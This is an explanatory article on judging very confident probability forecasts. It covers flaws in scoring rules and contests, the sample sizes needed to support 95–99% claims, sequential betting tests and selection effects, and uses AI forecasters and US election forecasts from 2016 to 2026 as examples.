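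Serafini and colleagues' main warning is about the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists had used to rank earthquake models. It treats forecasts as bets against one another. If the event happens, a forecaster receives

(own probability ÷ average probability of all forecasters) − 1,

and if it doesn't, the same formula applies to the probabilities of "no". The score is proper when two forecasters compete directly, but not when there are more. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and a large field of forecasters averages 0.2%. Someone who says 0% then expects twice the reward of someone who says 0.1%. The score favours forecasts on the opposite side of the truth from the crowd, and could lead officials to choose a model that gives false reassurance.

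Even the Brier score can become improper when it is averaged over the time a question stays open. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, studied Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that averaged scores this way. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of resigning in two weeks, and the question otherwise settles as "no" after a year. If the leader resigns, the forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score. If not, they make up only 2/52 of it. An exaggerated early forecast is therefore penalized only lightly if the leader stays, and the opening forecast with the best expected score is 74%. Weighting the score by the question's planned length solves the problem.

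Good Judgment's staff told Sempere and Lawsen that they had raised the flaw during the US intelligence tournament that made superforecasters famous, but other participants voted not to correct it. The flaw can reward extremising, so it may have helped that method succeed in the tournament. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small.

### Contests, publicity and discarded accounts

A proper score encourages honesty only in forecasters who want the best expected score, but many contests reward only the top scorers. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest on a single question between two forecasters, one who thinks the event is 80% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. Reporting 95% instead would let her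 win if it happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

Andrew Landgraf reasoned this way when he won a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated 10,000 tournaments of ten questions each. Skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and changed their answer at random to 0% or 100% reached the top five most often. Honest forecasters of equal skill did worst, behind even unskilled ones. So in a short contest, a forecast of 100% may be on the question the forecaster knew least about.

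Adding questions reduces this advantage, but by less if the questions share a cause. Suppose an election is a toss-up and dozens of other questions depend on who wins. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain will do extremely well half the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that AI forecasters could top rankings this way, though it is unclear whether any do. The paper recommends testing them on several separate periods.

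A developer who tests 20 versions of an AI forecaster and releases the top scorer is running a winner-take-all contest. The winner may be a version that exaggerates and got lucky, even if it didn't exaggerate on purpose. Even without exaggeration, the winning model's score on a public leaderboard tends to overstate its true performance, according to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which recommends publishing the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold.

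Forecasters can also improve their average Brier scores by answering only questions that are nearly settled. Someone with an average of 0.09 should expect it to get worse after answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly.

Publicity may matter more than prizes, and Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters can choose which results to publicise. A 99% forecast of a surprising event attracts attention if it comes true, but few people may remember it otherwise. Deleting accounts makes this selection easier. With 1,024 accounts, a person can cover every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. One account will have given 99% to all ten correct answers, and the owner can delete the rest. Nobody can detect this from the surviving account's score, whatever the scoring rule. For the same reason, the founder's claim that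 an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi is hard to assess without knowing how many other attempts failed.

### Lotteries and other remedies

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest picks its winner from the forecasts and outcomes alone, an honest forecast can't always be strictly better than every dishonest one. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest forecasts must do as well as the honest one.

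They propose a lottery instead. With *n* forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier loss. Subtracting the others' average does no harm, because a forecaster's own answer doesn't affect it. In the two-person contest above, the forecaster who believes 80% now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she says so, and 48.5% if she says 100%.

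The disadvantage is that the better forecaster often loses. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But the method guarantees honest forecasts only if forecasters treat the questions as unrelated, which they could not do if many depended on one election.

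The lottery also can't use the log score, because log-score losses have no limit. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest can both guarantee honesty and reliably favour the forecaster who is more accurate by the log score. A lottery based on the Brier score still barely penalises exaggeration near 0% and 100%. With two contestants, someone who believes an event is 99% likely but reports 99.9% lowers their chance of winning by only 0.004 percentage points.

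Sempere and Lawsen suggest making everyone answer every question, so that forecasters can't pick easy ones. They also suggest keeping winners anonymous, so that forecasters can't become famous by exaggerating. Companies that enter tournaments to advertise their AI forecasters are unlikely to agree to anonymity.

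## Count how many past forecasts the claim needs behind it

A score sums up a whole set of forecasts, but someone relying on a 99% forecast needs to know how often events happened when this forecaster gave them a 99% chance. They also need to know whether it has made enough 99% forecasts to distinguish that rate from 95%.

### Grouping the forecasts

To measure calibration, people usually group past forecasts by the probability given, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and count how often the events in each group happened. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999) describes plotting that frequency against the midpoint of each group. This chart is a reliability diagram. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal, where frequency equals probability, and an overconfident forecaster's points fall below the diagonal at high probabilities.

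Forecasters' stated probabilities can be far higher than the rate at which their forecasts come true. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits' ten-year forecasts from 1985 to 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

An AI model did no better in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). The paper compares the model's results on 87 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, with its stated chances of solving them.

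| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. It was still fairly good at ranking them. When a problem it solved was paired with one it didn't, it had given the solved one the higher probability about 71% of the time.

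The Brier score combines these two qualities, and a standard formula separates them again:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts in each group and how often the events in that group happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall rate. It measures useful sharpness, because it grows only when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate, and no forecaster can change it, because it depends only on the outcomes. For the 87 problems, calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty is roughly 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350. The published score is 0.351, because forecasts within a group differ slightly. Calibration error, which here reflects exaggeration, therefore accounts for about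 three-quarters of the score.

This model never gave a 99% forecast, so its record doesn't show how accurate such forecasts would be. Its highest forecast was 90%, which it gave only once, for a problem it failed to solve.

### Why "90 to 100%" is too wide

Suppose an AI forecaster says 99.5% every time and is right 95% of the time. The events it predicts fail to happen ten times as often as its forecasts imply. But on a chart that plots each group's observed frequency against the midpoint of its range, the point for the 90–100% group sits on the diagonal, at 95%.

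Plotting against the average forecast would expose this forecaster but miss some others. Suppose 96 of 100 forecasts made at 91% come true, as do 95 of 100 made at 99.5%. Together, the forecasts imply 190.5 successes and there were 191, so the group looks almost perfect, even though the 99.5% forecasts were far too confident and the 91% forecasts slightly too cautious.

Summary figures also hide the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested AI models on 300 Kalshi questions. It reports an average gap between probability and frequency of about 0.03 to 0.05 for superforecasters, which it considers much better than the models' results. That is good calibration by ordinary standards, but a gap of 0.04 is the difference between 95% and 99%.

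Narrower groups near the ends of the probability scale, such as 98–99.5% and above 99.5%, fix this problem but leave fewer forecasts in each group. Even without this extra division, some subject categories among the 300 Kalshi questions contained only one to four questions.

### How long the record has to be

Suppose every forecast in a group came true. If such events really happened only 95% of the time, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 59. A clean record of 59 independent forecasts therefore supports a success rate of at least 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For any other rate *p*, the number needed is

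*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln *p*, rounded up,

or roughly 3 divided by the claimed failure rate. For 99.5% the answer is 598. Misses raise the requirement considerably.

| Success rate to support | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A record of 299 forecasts with one miss supports a claim of only about 98.4%, and with two misses about 97.9%. US presidential elections are held every four years, so even the 59 forecasts would take more than two centuries to collect.

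These requirements are hard to meet even for a well-calibrated system. If its 99% forecasts come true exactly 99% of the time, it has only a 5% chance of getting 299 in a row right. A fairer requirement is that its 99% forecasts come true at least 95% of the time. The same system would pass a test of this requirement about 55% of the time if the test demanded 59 straight successes, and about 87% of the time if it allowed up to two misses in 124 forecasts. A reader who accepts this weaker test should treat the system's next 99% forecast as "probably above 95%".

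As with a single forecast, a miss is much stronger evidence than a hit. A forecaster whose 99.9% forecasts were right 99.9% of the time would have about a 0.1% chance of two or more misses in the first 50. But if all 50 came true, the forecaster's long-run hit rate could still be as low as 94%.

### Many forecasts, little information

All these numbers hold only if the forecasts are independent, meaning that a miss on one question doesn't make a miss on another more likely. Election forecasts can be far from independent. A forecaster who misjudges the national mood will tend to be wrong about many of the 435 US House seats on the same night.

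The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two outcomes. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each outcome has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent outcomes has variance *v*/*n*. Correlation adds a term for every pair, and the variance becomes (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), which is what a smaller independent sample would give.

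With 435 seats and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 435 ÷ 44.4, or about ten. More seats would hardly help, because it can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is ten here. For 99% forecasts, a correlation of 0.1 means that after a miss in one seat, the chance of a miss in any other given seat rises from 1% to about 11%. To match 299 independent forecasts, a forecaster would need about 31 such elections, which would take 60 years.

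The same discount applies to an AI forecaster's record if dozens of its questions depend on one ceasefire or one court ruling. Repeated forecasts of the same event need an even larger discount. If a system forecasts a 99% chance that a prime minister will stay in office through the end of the year, and repeats that forecast every day for 100 days, it has made 100 forecasts about one event.

Correlation also weakens evidence against a forecaster. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* calculates that if the 87 outcomes were independent and the stated probabilities correct, the chance of nine or fewer solutions would be about 1 in 10²⁴. But the problems come from one field, so one gap in the model's abilities could cause many failures. If the correlation were 0.1, the 87 problems would provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and the chance would be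 roughly 3 in 1,000. The model still looks overconfident, but the evidence is much weaker.

People rarely know *ρ*, and they can't estimate it well from a record with only a few misses. The formula also assumes the same correlation between every pair. It is better for showing how far a sample could shrink than for producing an exact figure.

### A running bet against the forecaster

A fixed sample size is awkward for judging an AI forecaster because its questions settle at different times and people look at the results as they come in. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes betting against the forecaster instead, with play money if necessary, at the prices its probabilities imply.

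Suppose a forecaster keeps saying 99% and a sceptic thinks 95% is right. At the forecaster's prices, a ticket that pays $1 costs 99 cents for "yes" and 1 cent for "no". The sceptic starts with $1 and bets all her money on each forecast, 95% of it on "yes" and 5% on "no". Her money is multiplied by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, if the event happens, and by 0.05/0.01, or 5, if it doesn't. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, show that these multipliers make her money grow fastest on average if 95% is the true rate.

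| Misses in 100 forecasts | What the sceptic's $1 becomes |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.02 |
| 1 | $0.08 |
| 2 | $0.44 |
| 3 | $2.29 |
| 4 | $11.92 |
| 5 | $62.12 |

The final sum is the strength of the evidence, as used in Bayes' theorem. A record of five misses in 100 is 62 times as probable with a true rate of 95% as with one of 99%. The probability that the forecaster is wrong also depends on how credible each rate seemed beforehand, so someone who began by thinking 99% ten times as credible as 95% should now favour 95% by about 6 to 1. As a rough guide, *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* suggests that multiplying the money by 5 may merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 may be conclusive.

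The sceptic can stop whenever she likes. If the forecaster's 99% is right, each bet is fair, because 0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 5 equals 1, apart from rounding. No plan for when to quit can give her an expected profit from fair bets. If she quits as soon as she has at least $20, her average final sum is at least $20 times the chance of ever getting there. That average can't exceed the $1 she started with, so the chance is at most 1 in 20. Mathematicians call this Ville's inequality.

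Ordinary significance tests are invalid if the tester decides when to stop after looking at the data. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) imagine a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. If she tests the model then, the result is invalid. If she waits, an opposite bias in the second half of the year could cancel the first. In a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel, common tests that should wrongly reject a forecaster 5% of the time did so up to 15% of the time when the tester could stop at will.

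However, a betting test usually needs more data, and its result depends on how the sceptic bets. If the true rate is 95%, the sceptic above typically needs about 73 forecasts to reach $20. If the true rate is 98%, she slowly loses money, even though events fail twice as often as the forecaster claims. A sceptic who instead bet as if the true rate were 98% would typically need about 765 forecasts to reach $20.

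Multiplying the stake works when each question settles before the forecaster gives the next probability, because the forecaster can then take earlier outcomes into account and the test doesn't have to assume independence. It fails for 435 seats that settle on the same night, since their outcomes may be correlated. If the forecaster said 99% for all of them and 20 went the other way, multiplying would turn $1 into about $3.5 million. The sceptic should instead divide her $1 equally among the seats and add up the results, which gives about $1.15. This averaging is valid however strongly the outcomes are correlated, but it will often miss real overconfidence.

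### Calibration without knowledge

Even a very long record of good calibration has limits as evidence, and some of them come from mathematical proofs.

A forecaster's confidence in its own calibration is weak evidence that it is calibrated. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proves that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability and learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each error averages zero, so the errors must eventually cancel. This holds even for a forecaster who is consistently and confidently wrong. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), Kadane and Lichtenstein add that the result depends on feedback, so someone who issues hundreds of forecasts before learning any of the outcomes need not expect to be calibrated.

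Dawid found this troubling, because a forecaster who was certain of being calibrated could never learn from a bad record. The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that no finite run of outcomes contradicts a claim about the infinite future. Dawid didn't see this as a problem for a constructed system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because its users never regarded it as infallible and can change or discard it when its predictions don't match what happens. The same applies to an AI forecaster, as long as someone outside it keeps the record.

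Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can pass a calibration test on any sequence of wet and dry days. The later version of the proof in *Calibration* treats forecasting as a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature, which picks the weather to make the forecaster look bad. If Nature had to announce its plan first, including the odds of any dice it would roll, the forecaster could calculate each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest 1%, and end up calibrated to within about that margin. The minimax theorem, which applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the forecaster can do just as well without hearing the plan, by choosing forecasts partly at random. This strategy works against every plan Nature could adopt, so using it requires no knowledge of meteorology.

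The randomness is essential because any fixed forecasting rule can fail, as Oakes (1985) showed. For example, rain could be 1% likely whenever the rule gives 99%. But forecasters can always randomise, and changing the test doesn't help much. Foster and Vohra describe a result by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about every test that ends after a finite number of forecasts and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would nearly always pass. For each such test, an ignorant forecaster has a strategy that is just as likely to pass.

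The theorem is less damaging to extreme forecasts than it sounds. It guarantees calibration in the long run but not sharpness, so the ignorant forecaster can't produce correct 99% forecasts at will. If a system gave 99% forecasts for a thousand events and 990 of them happened, its forecasts matched the actual frequency, but picking those events may not have taken any skill.

A developer can make an AI forecaster look well calibrated at 99% by adding easy questions. Suppose the forecaster gives 99% to 80 difficult political questions and gets eight wrong, a failure rate of 10%. Its developer adds 720 questions with obvious answers, such as whether Canada will still exist next month, and the forecaster gives those 99% too and gets them all right. It now has 792 successes in 800, which is exactly 99%. Most of those successes came from the easy questions, so they are weak evidence that its next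 99% forecast about a coup is reliable.

### Rivals on the same questions

One reply is to stop testing calibration by itself. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) recommend the Brier score because it also reflects how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, a skill no trick can guarantee. They also prove that people can correct poor calibration as forecasts arrive without losing that skill. The user replaces each probability with how often events happened when the forecaster gave that probability before. If a system's 99% forecasts have come true 96% of the time, the user reads the next one as 96%. Over a long run, this lowers the Brier score by about the whole calibration error, but it doesn't help with a system that has forecast 99% only twice before.

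A low Brier score may still come from easy questions, so it is better to compare forecasters on the same ones. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time. The uninformed expert can no longer succeed just by matching frequencies, because the informed one will give higher probabilities to what actually happens. Adding easy questions doesn't help much either, because a competent rival will also be nearly certain that Canada will survive, so those questions barely affect the comparison.

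Only questions on which two forecasters disagree help show which is better. Suppose an AI forecaster gives events a 99% chance and a prediction market gives them 90%. Each success favours the AI by a factor of 1.1 (0.99/0.90), and each failure favours the market by a factor of 10. After 32 successes in a row, the record favours the AI by about 20 to 1. That is far fewer than the 299 straight successes needed to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 99%, because the comparison tests only whether 99% fits the record better than 90%. The true rate could still be 97%. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) provides methods for comparing average scores that, like this comparison, remain valid whenever the tester stops.

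Comparing rival forecasters has a weakness too. Foster and Vohra cite a proof that if none of the rivals knows the truth, they can all pass the comparison with false forecasts. So beating or agreeing with a poor rival is weak evidence for an extreme probability.

Other replies change the rules of the test. The economist Colin Stewart shows that testing can work if the tester starts with some view of how the world behaves and accepts a small risk of failing a genuine expert. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is so hard that much commercial encryption depends on it. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be sceptical when a forecaster passes a test far simpler than the forecaster itself. This description fits a language model assessed with a reliability diagram fairly well.

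### Choosing forecasts after the outcome

All these tests assume that nobody used the outcomes to decide which forecasts to count. Dawid's theorem allows a tester to pick almost any set of days, such as Mondays or days after rain, as long as the choice comes before the outcome. Without that condition the theorem would be false, because a tester could count only the dry days and find that it never rained when the forecaster gave a 99% chance of rain.

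The public often breaks this rule by judging forecasters only after a disaster, which rewards anyone who always predicts one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) lists headlines such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so" about people who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis.

A simulation of 10,000 outcomes demonstrated this. One forecaster made the best possible forecast each time, while an "extremist" took the same forecast and added a large constant. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was 6.96, about ten times the other forecaster's 0.67. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12.

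The effect can be even stronger with probabilities. Suppose ten coups occur in 1,000 cases. If an evaluator looks only at the ten coups, an alarmist who gave every case 99% looks far better than a calibrated forecaster who gave every case 1%. If the evaluator instead groups all the cases by forecast, it becomes clear that no coup occurred in 990 of the 1,000 cases to which the alarmist gave 99%. People who care mainly about disasters can still focus on them by selecting countries that were already unstable when the forecasts were made, or by using proper scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes.

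Quoting only successes has the same effect. A company whose 99% forecasts come true 90% of the time will have about 900 successes in 1,000 such forecasts. It could publish only 299 of those successes and appear to meet the standard for 99%. The required sample sizes are valid only if the list contains every 99% forecast the system made, including those on questions the company later withdrew.

Critics can be selective too. Someone who divides a record into wars, elections, court cases and 17 other subjects will probably find one in which the forecaster did badly. The betting approach can correct for this by counting the money from every bet. A critic who bets $1 on each of 20 subjects, loses 19 of the bets and gets $20 back on the last has only broken even, and so has no evidence against the forecaster.

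## What election forecasts show about 95% and 99%

Election forecasters publish their probabilities before the vote, and anyone can compare them with the result. US elections therefore provide the longest public record of highly confident forecasts of one-off events. The record includes forecasts of 98% and 99% that were wrong in 2016, one of about 95% that was wrong in August 2026, and others of 98% and 99% that were right less than three months later.

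### One lead, several probabilities

Before the 2016 presidential election, which Donald Trump won, HuffPost gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning. The Princeton Election Consortium, the neuroscientist Sam Wang's forecasting site, gave her 99%. FiveThirtyEight, which Nate Silver founded, gave her 71.4%, according to Quanta Magazine (2016).

The forecasters largely agreed about who was ahead. According to Votamatic, another forecasting site, every poll-based model's best guess had Clinton winning the same states and 323 electoral votes. The forecasters disagreed about how far the polls could all be wrong in the same direction. Averaging many polls cancels most of the error that comes from interviewing only a sample of voters, but it doesn't cancel errors that the polls share. If one candidate's supporters are less willing to answer surveys, for example, every poll will underestimate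 that candidate's support.

A simple model shows how much this assumption matters. If the error in a candidate's lead follows a bell curve, then

chance of winning = Φ(lead ÷ standard deviation of the error),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. The standard deviation measures the typical size of the error. For a lead of 2.5 percentage points, the formula gives these results.

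| Standard deviation of the error | Chance of winning | Odds in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 99.4% | 160 to 1 |
| 1.5 points | 95.2% | 20 to 1 |
| 2.5 points | 84.1% | 5.3 to 1 |
| 4 points | 73.4% | 2.8 to 1 |

The polls are the same in every row. A forecaster can move from near certainty to moderate confidence by changing one assumption about how accurate the polls are.

Two days before the election, Wang (2016) explained in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* that his forecast depended on the typical polling error he assumed. Clinton led by 2.6 points, meaning that all the polls would have had to shift 2.6 points towards Trump to make the race a toss-up. Wang assumed a typical error of less than one point and used a curve that gives large errors a higher probability than the bell curve does. These assumptions gave Clinton a 98–99% chance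 of winning. An assumed error of 1.1 points would have given her 95%, and Wang accepted that 1.1 was more reasonable but declined to change the calculation so late. An assumed error of five points would have brought the forecast close to FiveThirtyEight's, but Wang saw no precedent for state polls missing by that much against the leading candidate.

On election day, Wang (2016) gave Clinton a 93% chance of winning in *Final Projections 2016*, using the 1.1-point error and a lead that had shrunk to 2.2 points. The day after, Wang still referred to the site's forecast as 99%. A reader could therefore have found two probabilities from the same forecaster, one implying a 7% risk that Clinton would lose and the other a 1% risk.

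Wang had judged the shared error partly by how much Clinton's lead moved during the campaign and partly by how close the final polls had come in a few recent elections. The first method can't detect a constant bias. If every poll overstates a candidate by three points from June to November, the error doesn't move the lead. HuffPost's forecaster made a similar mistake, and later described looking at "the consistency of the polls" and seeing no reason to doubt them. Agreement among the polls was weak evidence that they were right, as is agreement among repeated runs of one language model.

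### What the forecasters said afterwards

In *Looking ahead*, Wang (2016) wrote that he had underestimated the shared error by a factor of five, and that this explained the gap between his 99% and the lower figures elsewhere. He wrote, "Polls failed, and I amplified that failure." In a later post for the Princeton Election Consortium, he traced the mistake to July, when he set up the model and the number seemed like "a minor parameter". He had assumed less than one point of error, while FiveThirtyEight had assumed about four, although both sites had very similar estimates of Clinton's lead.

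HuffPost's forecaster defended the model's structure and blamed the data, but also admitted to putting too much trust in polls, which were the model's only input. The forecaster conceded that Silver had been right that polling errors could all go in one direction.

Silver had made this criticism before the vote, in a tweet on 5 November 2016 that said a forecast of 98% or 99% "is not defensible based on the empirical evidence" (quoted in Washington Monthly, 2016). The timing matters because critics can always find a flaw in a forecast that has just failed. Silver's objection concerned past polling errors, which anyone could have checked before the election.

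The result was also fairly strong evidence for FiveThirtyEight's forecast over Wang's. FiveThirtyEight had given Trump a 28.6% chance of winning and Wang's site had given him 1%, so his victory favoured FiveThirtyEight's forecast by about 29 to 1. A Clinton victory would have favoured Wang's 99% forecast by only 1.4 to 1. The economist Justin Wolfers told PBS that a football kicker who misses a field goal will get dozens more attempts, while Clinton had only one chance. With only one result, there is good reason not to call FiveThirtyEight's 71.4% for Clinton correct. A 50% forecast would have given Trump's victory an even higher probability, and one election cannot settle which of the two was better.

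State results add a little more evidence. Stitch Fix's *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times* (2016) notes that FiveThirtyEight and Wang favoured the same candidate in all 50 states and were wrong about the same five: Florida, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Five was the most likely number of misses under FiveThirtyEight's probabilities and near the high end of the plausible range under Wang's. But Trump won all five states, so one shared polling error may explain most of the misses, and they are much weaker evidence than five unrelated misses would be.

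Quanta Magazine recalculated two forecasts, one of 70% and one of 99%, as if their models had included a shared error of four points, the size of the polling miss in Michigan. The 70% forecast fell to 47% and the 99% forecast to 37%. The more confident forecast fell further because, when a model allows for only small errors, any change in the lead has a large effect on the probability.

### 2020 and 2024

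In 2020, FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Joe Biden an 89% chance, and Biden won. Before that election, Wang changed one line of code to assume at least two points of shared polling error, and wrote in a letter published by the Princeton Election Consortium that the new setting would have given Clinton a 68% chance in 2016. But the letter lists Clinton's final lead as 1.1 points, while the election-day forecast had it at 2.2. With a 2.2-point lead and the same type of curve as before, the new setting gives about 82%. The change was sensible, but it would have reduced the overconfidence less than Wang suggested.

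Before the 2020 election, an early version of The Economist's model gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, according to *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020). The forecasters thought this was too high, went back through the model and found bugs in the code. They also increased the correlation between the states, which made a large national error more likely. The revised model gave Biden a 98% chance, doubling his chance of losing the popular vote from 1% to 2%.

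They also show how sensitive these probabilities are to the forecast vote share and its standard deviation. Suppose Biden needs 51.7% of the two-party vote to win the presidency and is forecast to get 54%, with a standard deviation of two points. His chance of winning is then 87.5%. Lowering his forecast vote share by half a point reduces that chance to 81.6%, and nobody can measure public opinion precisely enough to rule out an error of half a point. When the forecast is more extreme, the same change increases the chance of losing by a larger proportion. If Biden's chance of winning had been 99%, lowering his forecast vote share by half a point would have raised his chance of losing from 1% to 1.9%. Increasing the standard deviation from two points to three instead would have raised it to 6%.

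The 2024 presidential race produced little evidence about extreme confidence, because the best-known models ended close to 50–50, and a forecaster who gives 50% gets the same score whoever wins. *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi acquired a "near-infallible reputation" after favouring the right candidate in every state. That record is weak evidence of accuracy, because most states were easy to call and the close ones tend to move together. If a market gave Trump 60% and a model gave him 50%, his victory would be only 1.2 times as likely under the market's forecast as under the model's.

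### "5% is not 0%"

Wisconsin's Democrats chose their candidate for governor in August 2026. *Latest Betting Odds Give Francesca Hong A 70% Chance of Being The* (Schumacher, 2026) reported on 20 July that Hong had a 70% chance of winning on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. By the vote, both markets put her chance at about 95%. David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point.

Polymarket deleted a post that had advertised Hong's chance as 96%. Kalshi co-founder Luana Lopes Lara wrote, "5% is not 0%." Her co-founder Tarek Mansour, the company's chief executive, replied to critics that 95% still left the underdog about one chance in 20.

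This is true, but it doesn't show whether 95% was a good forecast. It would be equally true after each defeat if 20, rather than five, of every 100 favourites that Kalshi priced at about 95% had lost. To defend the forecast, Kalshi would have to publish the results of all its other election contracts that stood at about 95% shortly before the vote.

Grigera Naón mentions two other candidates who lost in 2026 after the markets had given them about 75%: Spencer Pratt, who failed to reach the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, and Thomas Massie, who lost a Republican primary in Kentucky. About a quarter of such favourites should lose, so two defeats are not evidence of overconfidence unless critics also report how many favourites won.

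Hong's defeat should still reduce trust in the markets somewhat. If a rival forecaster had given her 80%, the result would favour the rival by 4 to 1. The markets' earlier prices also did better than their later ones. Going from 70% to 95% multiplies the odds by about eight, so traders must have seen the news of those three weeks as strong evidence for Hong. Polls had also pointed to an easy win for her. If traders on both markets relied on those polls, the polls, Kalshi and Polymarket together were little more than one source of evidence.

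### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026, forecasters agreed that the Democrats would probably win the House of Representatives, but disagreed about how likely that was. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists most of the final forecasts, including the 98% from Morris's own site. The polling company Focaldata published a 99% forecast in *US midterm elections 2026* (2026). The Democrats won the House comfortably. The table compares each forecast with the least confident one, Decision Desk HQ's 84%.

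| Forecaster | Chance of a Democratic House | Democratic win favours it over 84% by | Republican win would have favoured 84% over it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focaldata | 99% | 1.18 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 1.17 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 1.14 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 1.13 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 1.12 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| The Economist, Split Ticket | 92–93% | 1.1 to 1 | 2–2.3 to 1 |
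| VoteHub | 89% | 1.06 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

The result therefore favours the 98% forecast over the 84% forecast by only 1.17 to 1 (0.98 ÷ 0.84), whereas a Republican win would have favoured the 84% forecast by 8 to 1 (0.16 ÷ 0.02). If the two forecasters repeated these numbers at every House election and the favourite kept winning, it would take 20 elections, or 40 years, for the record to favour 98% by 20 to 1. A single loss by the favourite would then cut those odds by a factor of eight.

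Forecasts for the Senate differed more. Silver Bulletin gave the Democrats 82%, FiftyPlusOne 79%, Polymarket 76%, Kalshi 75.5% and Focaldata 67%, while The Economist gave them an even chance. The Democrats won the Senate too, which favours Silver Bulletin over The Economist by about 1.6 to 1. This is also weak evidence, and simply multiplying it by the House result would treat the two as independent, when a good night for the Democrats would raise their chances in both chambers.

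A perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a Brier score of 0 only by giving 0% or 100% every time. Someone who gives 98% to events that happen 98% of the time scores 0.0004 for each event that happens and 0.9604 for each one that doesn't, which averages 0.0196. A single outcome also can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Morris makes two common mistakes in calling the Brier score the standard tool for testing calibration and saying that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0.

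FiftyPlusOne's score of 0.0003 for the House therefore shows only that its forecast gave a high probability to something that happened. Focaldata, which Morris's ranking leaves out, would have scored 0.0001. A commentator who had declared a Democratic victory certain would have scored a perfect 0.

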